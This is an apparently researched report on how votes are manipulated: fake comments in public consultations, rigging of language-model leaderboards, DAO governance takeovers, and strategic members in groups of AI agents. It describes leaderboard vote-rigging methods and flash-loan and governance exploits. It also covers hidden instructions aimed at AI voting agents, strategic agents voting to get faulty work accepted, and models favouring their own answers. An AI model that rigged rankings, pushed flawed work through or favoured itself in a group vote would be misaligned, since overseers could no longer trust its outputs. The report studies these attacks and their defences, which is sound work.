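The argument assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer instead let each voter cast one free vote and pay c for every further one, where c is a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. Under their rule, a unanimous choice wins. If both options have votes, the one that leads by d votes wins with probability

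min(1, ½ + cd).

An extra vote costs c and raises an option's chance of winning by at most c, so nobody gains by buying one. With c = 0.15, an option leading 3–2 wins 65% of the time, and one leading 5–2 wins 95% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other false-name-proof rule of this kind gives the leading option a better chance at any vote count.

A lead of 1/(2c) votes makes victory certain. Leads usually grow with the electorate, so the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches one. The number of voters needed depends on the stakes. If an account costs 50 cents and winning is worth $1,000, c is 0.0005 and certainty requires a lead of 1,000 votes. A 51–49 majority among 10,000 voters would win only 60% of the time. The organiser has to set c for the participant with the most to gain, so if a company has $10 million at stake, the necessary lead is ten million votes.

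Coalitions that share the cost cause more trouble. Suppose the vote is tied at 2–2 and c is 0.15. If A's two supporters each add one vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer found the most responsive rule that removes this temptation too. If A leads by x votes to y, A wins with probability

½ + c × (1/y + 1/(y + 1) + … + 1/(x − 1)),

up to a maximum of 1. A 5–2 lead now wins 66% of the time instead of 95%. In a large electorate the sum depends almost entirely on the ratio of x to y, so additional voters no longer help. With c = 0.1, a 60–40 majority wins about 54% of the time, whether a thousand people vote or a million.

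### Tolerating a limited share of fakes

Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon accepted that some voters will be fake and asked how many a vote can withstand. According to *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), their approach gives the status quo a special role and requires that fake voters cannot change it against the will of the genuine voters (safety) and that genuine voters can still change it against the will of the fake ones (liveness).

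In a yes-or-no vote on a change, let σ be the fake share of all ballots. If half of the genuine voters and all the fakes support the change, it gets (1 − σ)/2 + σ = (1 + σ)/2 of the ballots. Requiring support above this threshold guarantees that most genuine voters support any change that passes. If every genuine voter supports the change and every fake opposes it, support is 1 − σ, which exceeds the threshold only if σ is below one third. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* reports this limit.

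| Fake share of ballots | Support needed to pass | Genuine support needed if all fakes oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 50% | over 50% |
| 10% | over 55% | over 61% |
| 20% | over 60% | over 75% |
| 30% | over 65% | over 93% |

The drawback is a bias against change, which an attacker who prefers the status quo can exploit. The organiser also needs a reliable upper estimate of σ, which is harder to get when genuine voters abstain. If fakes hold 10% of the accounts and all of them vote, but only half of the genuine voters do, the fakes cast 18% of the ballots. *Safe Voting* (2020) studies fake voters and abstention together.

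### Fake comments in public consultations

In the best-documented case, the share of fake comments far exceeded one third. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consulted the public before repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster access. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, all in favour of repeal. Its contractors attached real people's names and addresses to the comments, in one case using details from a data breach. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies had direct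 knowledge of the fraud.

On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments, and an unidentified source submitted another 1.6 million. The two sides' fake comments therefore nearly cancelled out, and the teenager alone submitted almost as many as a campaign by some of the country's largest companies.

A consultation has no voting rule, so fake comments work only if someone treats the number of comments as a measure of opinion. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. But the broadband campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", according to its internal documents.

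Until September 2026, people could inflate the public comment count on the federal site regulations.gov without writing extra comments. The site asked anyone who attached a file how many people it represented, and added any answer up to 999,999 to the count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test that raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the true figure was just over 164,000.

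The clearest recent case that may involve AI is from Southern California, where the board of the region's air quality agency voted 7–5 in June 2025 against phasing out gas-powered furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the phase-out through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. Such agenda items normally attract a handful of comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that agency insiders thought the comments almost certainly influenced the vote.

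However, the evidence of fraud is thin. The agency contacted about 175 of the apparent senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not written the comments. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency never definitively concluded that AI had generated the comments. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had approached more than half a million people. A response rate of 4% would produce 20,000 genuine messages, so the volume of comments alone is not proof of fraud. The board also had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's threat to challenge such rules in court. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports calls for an investigation, though the Sierra Club had supported the rejected rule.

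AI-run petition campaigns are so far mainly speculative. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) imagines an AI system that drafts a citizens' initiative in 2029 and runs the signature drive. Even in this scenario, the system targets sympathetic voters and does not invent fake ones.

### Rigging the leaderboards of language models

Public rankings of language models are another target, because a high place brings publicity and customers. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. This gives each AI model a score ξ such that model A should beat model B with probability

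e^ξ(A) / (e^ξ(A) + e^ξ(B)).

Leaderboards hide the models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, 696 dishonest votes moved the second-placed model to first place, and 3,127 moved the fifth-placed model there. Casting those 696 votes took about 45,000 prompts, because the chosen model appears in few of the pairings.

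Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can help a favoured model even by rigging votes between two other models, because all the scores depend on one another. In their simulations, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) traces this weakness to the Borda count, which Bradley–Terry rankings implicitly follow. A Borda voter can help a candidate by ranking its main rival below a weaker one, and a leaderboard voter can do the same one pair at a time. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes to a set of about 100,000 raised some models by as many as 20 places out of 55. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

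Manipulators can add fake candidates as well as fake voters. When Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of a strategically chosen model, another model rose from 19th place to 4th. A supporter who votes honestly can still tilt the ranking by writing every prompt in a language the favoured model handles unusually well. Together, the three methods raised a model by up to 45 places.

Scores near the top can be so close that a few votes change the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes, or three in 100,000, can change the top rankings.

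All these attacks took place in simulations. In January 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to rig its ranking, although a careful attempt would be hard to notice.

### What language models add

The net neutrality campaigns did not need modern language models. An attacker has to pay for each account and make it pass for a separate person, and language models mainly make the second task easier.

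*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) describes what a more advanced operation might look like. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

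Varied text gets past filters that look for copied messages, and an account with a consistent persona can pass a check of its history. The longer an account lasts, the more votes it can cast, which lowers the cost of each one. If a phone-verified account costs $5 and votes in 50 polls, each vote costs ten cents.

Much of the article by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues is a forecast. They expect that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of message variants and slowly shift a community's norms, but they say the resulting harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. The evidence they report from past campaigns is more modest. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Russia's human-run Twitter operation of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content.

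Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people working with AI tools to be the more immediate problem. In one state-backed campaign they cite, adopting AI coincided with publishing more articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

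Swarms are mainly a means of persuasion, but fake votes can persuade too. Suppose a poll of 100 people from the divided electorate described earlier finds 40 for C, 32 for A and 28 for B. Five fake answers for B would put B ahead of A, and the majority might then unite behind B without the attacker casting any fake ballots in the election itself.

### Defences and their costs

An organiser cannot keep out an attacker with unlimited money, but can make fake votes cost more than they are worth. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* puts the cost of an attack on a leaderboard at

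⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per action) + (cost of the software),

where N is the number of actions and m is the number each account may take before the site blocks it. Without defences, only the software costs much, at an estimated $440.

Rate limits lower m, the number of votes each account can cast. The attack with 45,000 prompts would need 450 accounts at 100 prompts each, or 4,500 at ten each, but a strict limit also blocks honest users who vote often. If the organiser rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would pay about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 in all. Rate limits don't help in a poll that allows only one vote per account, so the organiser has to make accounts harder to get.

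The usual way to keep out fake voters is to check identities. Requiring an email address or phone number is little trouble for honest users, since most already have one. Some planners suggest asking for a postcode, which is even easier, but that would not have stopped the broadband campaign's fake comments in 2017, which used real people's names and addresses. To catch such comments, an agency has to ask the people named, and the Californian agency got answers from only 3% of them. Stricter checks exclude people without documents, endanger dissidents who need anonymity, and may discourage people who fear a data leak.

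Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to avoid some of this. The holder proves to a website that they are a real person who has not already voted, without revealing who they are. But the issuer must ensure that nobody gets two credentials, usually by checking documents or biometric data such as an iris scan, which brings back the problems of exclusion and privacy. Schroeder and colleagues warn that such proof is "no panacea", partly because attackers can hijack verified accounts, and suggest rechecking holders from time to time. Holders could also rent out their credentials or hand them to an AI agent. An attacker would then have to pay a real person for each fake vote, probably well over 50 cents.

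Detection methods look for accounts that behave differently from honest ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested a statistical filter that flags users whose votes an honest user would be very unlikely to cast. It caught attackers who voted at random when their favourite was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. The site could catch these attackers by publishing a slightly altered ranking, but this would misinform everyone else. At its 1% significance level, the filter would also flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest users.

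Text filters have a similar problem. Members of genuine campaigns often send the same letter, so similar wording does not prove fraud, and a language model can word each fake letter differently. A California bill, SB 1159, would let agencies ignore AI-generated comments. Agencies would first have to recognise these comments, and some would come from residents who used a chatbot to express their own views.

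A random sample avoids most of these difficulties, because the organiser chooses participants from a register, so creating extra accounts does not help. A thousand answers are enough to estimate opinion to within about three percentage points. But if only 3% of people reply, as in the Californian check, the organiser needs to send about 35,000 invitations, and the people who reply may differ from those who do not. A sample also cannot replace a petition, whose purpose is to let anyone raise an issue.

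For consultations, an agency could survey a sample of people to measure opinion and read the open comments only for their arguments. Submitting the same argument a million times would then achieve nothing, although someone could still use a language model to overwhelm the staff with thousands of different ones. Most decentralised autonomous organisations count tokens instead of accounts, so splitting a holding among many accounts adds no votes.

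## Attacks on voting by token holders in decentralised organisations

Counting votes by token instead of by account stops people from gaining extra votes through fake accounts, but it also lets anyone buy votes on an exchange, and with them a say over the organisation's money. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), cites an estimate that DAOs hold more than $30 billion (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024).

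### From proposal to execution

A DAO keeps its funds and rules in blockchain programs called smart contracts. Members change the rules or spend the funds by token-weighted voting, with one vote for each token they hold or control. A proposal consists of code and a description of what the code does. It typically goes through five steps.

1. A member with enough tokens submits the proposal.
2. After a delay, the contract takes a snapshot of how many tokens each account holds or has received by delegation. This fixes everyone's voting power, so tokens bought later do not count.
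3. Members vote yes or no for a set period, usually several days, while the running tally is public.
4. The proposal passes if it has a majority and enough votes to meet a quorum.
5. After a second delay, the timelock, anyone can trigger the code, and the contract executes it.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs. Half vote on the blockchain in roughly this way. The other half vote for free on a website, and a few trusted members then carry out the result or refuse to.

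With only two options, an insincere ballot gains nothing, so attackers acquire more votes or mislead other members about what they are voting on.

### When an attack pays

An attack pays if the value it can capture exceeds the cost of controlling enough votes. That cost is usually less than the purchase price, because the attacker can resell the tokens. Suppose the attacker needs N tokens at price p, and the tokens lose a share d of their value before resale. The attack is profitable if the captured value V satisfies

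V > N × p × d + fees.

Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens worth $1 each and a treasury of $8 million in other currencies. Feichtinger and colleagues found that, on average, holders voted with only about 5% of all tokens. If the attack cuts the token price by 60%, the sums before fees are as follows.

| Tokens voting against | Tokens the attacker needs | Purchase price | Loss on resale | Profit |
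|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | just over 5 million | $5 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| 20% | just over 20 million | $20 million | $12 million | −$4 million |

The attack is no longer profitable once opponents vote with about 13% of the tokens. In practice the threshold would be lower, because large purchases drive up the token price. A treasury that consists mostly of the DAO's own tokens is also a less attractive target, because it loses value when the token price falls.

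Borrowing voting tokens can be cheaper than buying them, because the borrower returns the same tokens and does not bear the fall in their price. According to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023), the lending service Compound twice paid borrowers of its own voting token more in rewards than they owed in interest, so they earned money while gaining votes.

The snapshot can also help an attacker. In most of the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, holders must delegate their tokens before the snapshot to be able to vote, even if only to themselves. Several DAOs took the snapshot one block after a proposal was submitted, which is about 12 seconds on Ethereum. An attacker who delegated in advance can then vote, while holders who had not delegated cannot. In March 2024, six of the 26 DAOs studied had at least one account that held more tokens than all members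 had delegated in total.

### Beanstalk, Tornado Cash and Compound

The first large DAO, called The DAO, lost about $50 million in 2016 to an attacker who exploited a programming error. At that point the attacker's wallet held 5% of all ether, Ethereum's currency, according to Fortune (2026). The attacks in the three cases below used the voting process instead.

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to keep a stable value. On 17 April 2022 an attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, a type of loan that needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same blockchain transaction. The loan gave the attacker a two-thirds majority, enough to execute a proposal immediately under an emergency rule. The proposal's description promised a donation to Ukraine. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Beanstalk measured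 voting power at the moment of voting, so borrowed votes counted, and it had no delay before execution.

In May 2023, members of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, approved a proposal that closely resembled an earlier, harmless one but let its author replace the code after the vote. According to Fortune (2023), the attacker used the new code to create more than a million fake votes, took more than $1 million and then proposed to hand back control, which the members accepted. Higher turnout would not have prevented this, because the attacker changed the code after members had approved it.

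In the disputed Compound case, a large investor known as Humpy proposed three times in 2024 that Compound move some of its own tokens into an investment scheme run by his group.

| Submitted | Tokens requested | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 15 July | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 24 July | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

Pahari and colleagues found that 82% of the votes for the last proposal arrived in the final 34 minutes. A group of 29 accounts had gathered the tokens behind these votes over four months, mostly through exchanges and partly by borrowing. Members discussing the threat had estimated that the group held about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true figure. Two easy victories had probably also made opponents complacent.

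The 499,000 tokens were worth about $24 million, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *RaveDAO accused of pump-and-dump as token crashes 98%*, which also covers the Compound vote. At that price, the winning votes represented about $33 million in tokens, more than the sum at stake. The plan made financial sense only because the group could keep or resell its tokens. Nobody at Compound could veto the result, so its members negotiated. Humpy's side gave up the transfer in return for a plan to share profits with token holders who lock up their tokens. In August, members voted 1,398,783 to 0 to create a veto role.

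### The attacks of 2026

The security company Blockaid counted at least seven takeovers between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. The table shows three takeovers from Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers*. It also shows the attacks on Term Labs, from Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026), and Neutron, from White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*.

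| Target | Spent on votes | Taken | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token of Power (June) | over half of 16,384 tokens | $1.59 million | Proposal, vote and execution in one transaction |
| BonkDAO (July) | $4.4 million | about $20 million | Quorum of 1% of tokens, no timelock |
| BarnBridge (July) | about $600 | $777,000 | A vote could replace code that had access to users' wallets |
| Term Labs (August) | $951 | about $8.5 million | Cheap, thinly traded tokens controlled investors' funds |
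| Neutron | $20,200 | $1.8 million | Cheap tokens of a closing project controlled $9.5 million |

Rekt's *BonkDAO* reports that the attacker bought 882.1 billion tokens to meet a quorum of 879.95 billion, and that the proposal passed with three yes votes. The stolen funds were BONK tokens, so their value depended on the price after the theft. At the figures above, the attacker would still have profited unless the price fell by more than 82%.

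The other attacks did not need a large treasury. A token's price reflects what investors expect from a project, and it can fall almost to zero while the project's contracts still control other people's money. Years earlier, BarnBridge users had given its contracts permission to move their funds, and about 50 wallets had never revoked that permission. Abandoned projects also have few voters left to object. Two wallets voted on the closure of Abracadabra, a project with $21 million in bad debts, according to White's *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks*.

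EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) reports that a last-minute vote in October gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance, and that about $1 million in collateral was moved. Feichtinger and colleagues had already found accounts that could outvote everyone else in six DAOs, including Hifi, but nothing links those accounts to the attack.

### Renting votes and Dark DAOs

An attacker can also pay for votes without acquiring any tokens. Paladin Lending lets holders pool their tokens and rents out the voting power. Feichtinger and colleagues judged its pools too small to support an attack on their own.

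Ethereum's founder Vitalik Buterin has argued that small holders may sell their votes very cheaply. Suppose 50,000 people hold $100 in tokens each, and a malicious proposal would halve the price, so each would lose $50 if it passed. If each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the vote, selling her vote costs her half a cent on average. A briber who offered everyone one cent could control $5 million in tokens for $500, and the sellers would together lose $2.5 million.

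When someone buys votes on a public blockchain, other members can see the payments and respond, and the seller may change her vote after taking the money. A Dark DAO, an idea that Daian and colleagues introduced in a blog post, avoids both problems by running a confidential market for votes that enforces its own deals. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) presents a working prototype. The seller keeps her account for every other purpose, but the Dark DAO controls how it votes, and she cannot reverse that vote.

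*Liquefaction* (2024) argues that Dark DAOs also defeat Civitas and MACI, two voting systems designed to resist coercion. Such systems generally prevent a buyer from confirming that he got the vote he paid for, for example by letting the voter secretly change her ballot. That protection fails if she no longer has sole control of her voting key. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active Dark DAO in 2024, but one could exist without their knowledge because Dark DAOs are designed to be undetectable.

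### Whether buying control is an attack

Rekt asks whether the BonkDAO drain was theft or "democracy working exactly as designed". The attacker met every condition in the contract. On one view, the code is the whole agreement, and members who set a quorum of 1% have agreed to let 1% decide. Feichtinger and colleagues define attacks by their use of a "malicious proposal", so someone has to judge which proposals are malicious.

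One reasonable test of whether a proposal is an attack is whether it deceives voters. BonkDAO's proposal claimed to reward yes-voters but concealed a transfer of 4.43 trillion tokens to the attacker, according to the security company Halborn. Voters cannot be said to have agreed to that transfer.

Whether a vote counts as an attack also depends on who gets the money. DigixDAO's token holders voted to dissolve it and divide the treasury among all holders in proportion to their tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues do not count this as an attack, but they would if a majority had kept the whole treasury for itself. Company law generally stops majority shareholders from taking a company's cash for themselves, but a DAO's contract protects the minority in this way only if someone has programmed it to.

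The Compound case is harder to classify. Members knew what the proposal would do and had debated it, and the yes votes came from tokens that the group had bought or borrowed. But the group hid its voting strength, and the money would have gone to a scheme it controlled. This looks more like a hostile takeover than a theft, though a takeover can still harm the other owners.

### What AI agents could add

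Neither Blockaid nor Pahari and colleagues attribute any of these attacks to an AI agent. The claim that AI will make such attacks more common is based on tests of related skills and on argument.

An agent could watch many organisations at once. Treasuries, token prices, quorums and past turnout are public, so even a simple script can compare the cost of votes with the money in a treasury. Finding out what else a vote controls, as in the BarnBridge case, requires reading code. *Toward Web 4.0* describes *EVMbench*, a test based on 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, in which leading AI agents could find and exploit flaws without human help. However, the test covered programming errors rather than weak voting rules.

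Cheaper searching would matter most for small targets. If an attack takes $10,000 of an expert's time, a $5,000 treasury is not worth attacking even if the votes cost nothing. If an agent can do the same work for $100, the attack becomes profitable as long as the votes cost little. This is an inference, but the votes did cost very little in several of the 2026 attacks.

People have already written misleading proposals without any known help from AI. A language model could write more of them and adapt each one to its readers. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) used language models to infer what participants in 14 DAO forums cared about, in order to match token holders with suitable delegates. An attacker might use similar profiles to make a proposal appealing, but the study did not test this.

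Large numbers of proposals can also tire voters. The five DAOs whose votes Messias and Ide counted had received 2,059 proposals by June 2025. In 2023 an attacker posted more than 20 pointless proposals to Synthetify, an inactive DAO. After seeing that nobody else voted on them, the attacker submitted one that took the DAO's funds. AI could make such decoys harder to recognise, though this too is only a hypothesis.

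Attackers hardly need AI to time their votes for the last few minutes of voting, since the Compound group did it in 2024 and an ordinary program could do the same.

Misleading the AI agents that vote on people's behalf might be the cheapest method, because an attacker who fools a popular agent gains its clients' votes without buying any tokens. Researchers have tested hidden instructions on language models in a simulated deliberation, as described earlier, but there is no documented case of an attacker using such instructions to win a DAO vote. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the integration of AI and crypto as being in its very early stages, and treats which new threats are realistic as a question for research.

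### Defences

Taking the snapshot before voting starts prevents attackers from voting with flash-loaned tokens, because they have to repay the loan within one transaction, but they can still buy tokens in advance. A delay of several days before the snapshot gives other holders time to notice a proposal and delegate their tokens. A timelock, which delays the execution of a proposal after it passes, gives them time to cancel a malicious proposal or withdraw their money. Nine of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied had on-chain voting but no timelock. Both delays also slow down urgent decisions.

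Several DAOs have rules against last-minute voting. On the final day, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal, and three others extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated the Compound proposal. The remaining 44 DAOs had no such protection. Illuvium hides the tally until voting ends, so an apparent lead cannot make opponents complacent, but they also cannot see a threat building up.

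A higher quorum makes an attack more expensive, but if only 5% of tokens usually vote, a quorum of 10% would also block most ordinary business. It may be easier to limit how much an attacker can take with a single vote. If the DAO in the worked example let each proposal spend no more than 5% of the treasury, an attacker would gain $400,000 from one proposal and lose $3 million on the tokens. The limit would also have to cover code changes, and an attacker could still get around it with a series of proposals if nobody reacted.

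Of the defences against these attacks, a veto has the best record. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attacks by people who had acquired large numbers of tokens. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party could block the proposal. But a veto works only if someone is paying attention, and one of the successful attacks went through even though the DAO had a vetoer. A veto also gives a few people power over everyone else. At Venus, the vetoer cancelled a proposal to take control of the treasury even though it had a majority of the votes. Castro (2026), in *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*, reports that several large DAOs have moved towards more centralised structures.

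A DAO could also cap the voting power of any one AI agent, so that an attacker would gain less by misleading it. The cap would fail if an operator could divide the votes among several accounts. Quadratic voting, where voting power is the square root of the number of tokens, has the same problem. An owner of 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes with one account but 1,000 votes by spreading the tokens evenly over 100 accounts. Both ideas require identity checks, with the drawbacks described in the previous section. Optimism, another DAO, has added a second chamber in which each verified citizen has one vote.

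Automated screening is already in use, although it is unclear from the reports how much of it relies on AI. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) reports that monitoring caught a proposal against a token of the Reserve project that was nearly identical to the BonkDAO proposal, and that voters rejected it within 24 hours. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the exchange Binance detected, with less than 48 hours left, a suspicious proposal against a $1.2 million treasury. Blockaid sells a program that simulates a transaction and withholds its signature if the result looks malicious. These are companies' accounts of their own successes, and they give no rates for missed attacks or false alarms.

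Screening should work best against proposals whose code doesn't match their description. A screener that simulates the code and ignores the description is harder to fool with persuasive text or hidden instructions. Screening would have been little use at Compound, where members already knew where the money would go and disagreed about whether to send it.

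## Strategic members in groups of language-model agents

Groups of AI agents more often vote on what is correct than on what they want, unlike members of a DAO. Several agents answer the same question or check the same proof, and a decision protocol turns their answers or votes into one output. The members normally share a goal, but a strategic member has a different one, such as getting its own faulty work accepted, and votes to achieve it.

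### Four ways for agents to decide

Under majority vote, each agent votes for one answer, and an answer with more than half the votes wins. This works well if the agents are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently.

A ranked vote uses more information than a majority vote but relies on members to fill in the lower places sincerely. Suppose four of seven agents rank the correct answer X first, Y second and Z third, while the other three swap X and Y. Under the Borda count, X wins with 11 points to Y's 10. If two of the three move X to last place, X drops to 9 points and Y wins. A majority vote would have chosen X by four to three in both cases.

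In a consensus protocol, the agents discuss the question until all or a large share of them agree. The protocol relies on members changing their minds only for good reasons. A stubborn member can block a decision or wear the others down.

Unanimity can also lead honest members to vote against their own judgement. Suppose seven agents must all approve a proof, each judges proofs correctly 70% of the time, and good and bad proofs are equally common. An agent that thinks the proof is faulty can affect the decision only if the other six approve. If those six vote sincerely, the odds that the proof is good are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, even after counting the seventh agent's doubts, so it should approve too. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that jurors who reason this way can convict more innocent people under unanimity than under majority rule.

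Under a judge protocol, one agent reads the others' work and decides alone. A bloc of strategic members can try to mislead the judge but cannot outvote it. Anthropic used a judge protocol when it had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter decided which were new and valid.

Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, compared voting, consensus and judge protocols on seven sets of questions, using Llama 3 models. Consensus worked best on questions that mainly required knowledge, while voting and judges did better on logic. Adding agents could improve the results, but longer discussions made them worse. All the agents were trying to help, so the comparison does not rank the protocols by their resistance to strategic members. Kaesberg mentions a human example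 of strategic behavior, in which a citizens' task force on public housing switched from consensus to a two-thirds vote, which failed because some members strategically stayed away.

### What two hostile votes do to a majority

If seven agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least four are right is

Σ C(7, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(7−k), summed from k = 4 to 7,

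which is 87.4%. This is an instance of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The table shows what happens when some of the seven always vote for the wrong answer.

| Strategic members | Honest votes needed | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 87.4% |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 74.4% |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 52.8% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 24.0% |

A group with two strategic members that always vote wrongly does worse than one honest agent. But members can vote wrongly every time only if they know the right answer. If the two strategic members are right only 70% of the time and vote against whatever they believe, the group is right 69.8% of the time. The assumption that a member always votes wrongly fits one that submitted a faulty proof and knows it.

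Adding honest members helps, but slowly. With two strategic members, the group needs 17 honest ones to get back above 87.4%. If the strategic share stays the same as the group grows, extra members may not help at all. When honest members are right with probability p and a share a of the group always votes wrongly, the expected share of correct votes is (1 − a)p. It exceeds one half only if

a < 1 − 1/(2p).

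For p = 0.7 the limit is two sevenths, which is the share in the example, so even a very large group with that share would be right only about half the time. For p = 0.9 the limit is 44%.

These figures assume two possible answers. With four, honest agents' mistakes are split among three wrong answers. If each wrong answer is equally likely and the answer with the most votes wins, seven honest agents choose correctly 93.9% of the time, counting ties as failures. If two of the seven are strategic and vote for the same wrong answer, this falls to 66.5%.

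### When agents make the same mistakes

Copies of one model, or models trained on similar text, often fail on the same questions. As a simple illustration, suppose that on a share s of questions all honest agents give the same answer, right 70% of the time, and on the rest they err independently. Seven honest agents are then right with probability

0.7s + 0.874(1 − s).

If s is one half, the group's accuracy is 78.7%, so it loses half its advantage over a single agent. But shared judgement gives some protection against a small hostile minority, because five honest agents who agree outvote two strategic ones. With two strategic members, accuracy rises from 52.8% when errors are independent to 61.4% when s is one half. This protection disappears if an attacker can trigger the shared mistake, for example through the prompt injection described earlier.

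Using models from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. All eight reviews together still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings became more similar but no closer to the human ratings.

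The researchers then had nine models decide which papers to accept. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, but on 5.8% when they read human ones. The study measures agreement with people, who may be wrong, so a reviewer gets no credit for a valid point that no human noticed. But it shows that unanimity among models from different families is weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be.

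### The one-third limit

In 1980 the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group of n computers exchanging unsigned messages can reliably agree despite f faulty members only if n is at least 3f + 1. The limit covers deliberate strategy as well as breakdowns, because a faulty computer may do anything, including sending different false messages to different members.

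In a majority vote among three agents, A votes yes, B votes no, and C tells A that it votes yes but tells B that it votes no. A therefore counts a majority for yes, while B counts a majority for no. Comparing what C told them does not settle the disagreement, because A cannot tell whether C lied to B or B is lying about what C said.

A suitable protocol guarantees that the honest members reach the same decision and keep any answer they all held at the start, but it does not guarantee that the decision is correct. Seven agents with two faulty members satisfy the theorem's condition, yet a majority vote among them is right only 52.8% of the time in the example above. The theorem's limit does not apply when one trusted program collects a single ballot from each agent and announces the count, as in many of the experiments below, because no member can then report different votes to different peers.

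The theorem also assumes that honest members follow the protocol exactly. Language models can depart from the protocol without hostile intent, because they respond to names, running totals and confident arguments.

### Self-voting, herding and factions

The experiment with visible tallies described earlier, from *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, also tested the effect of labelling answers with the models' names. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 worked on 198 graduate-level science questions. An agent could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and each new answer restarted the vote. The table compares runs with anonymous labels to runs with the models' names.

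| | Anonymous | Named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's votes that went to its own answer | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| Questions on which GPT-5's answer won | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| Questions that ended in a tie | 14.1% | 23.2% |

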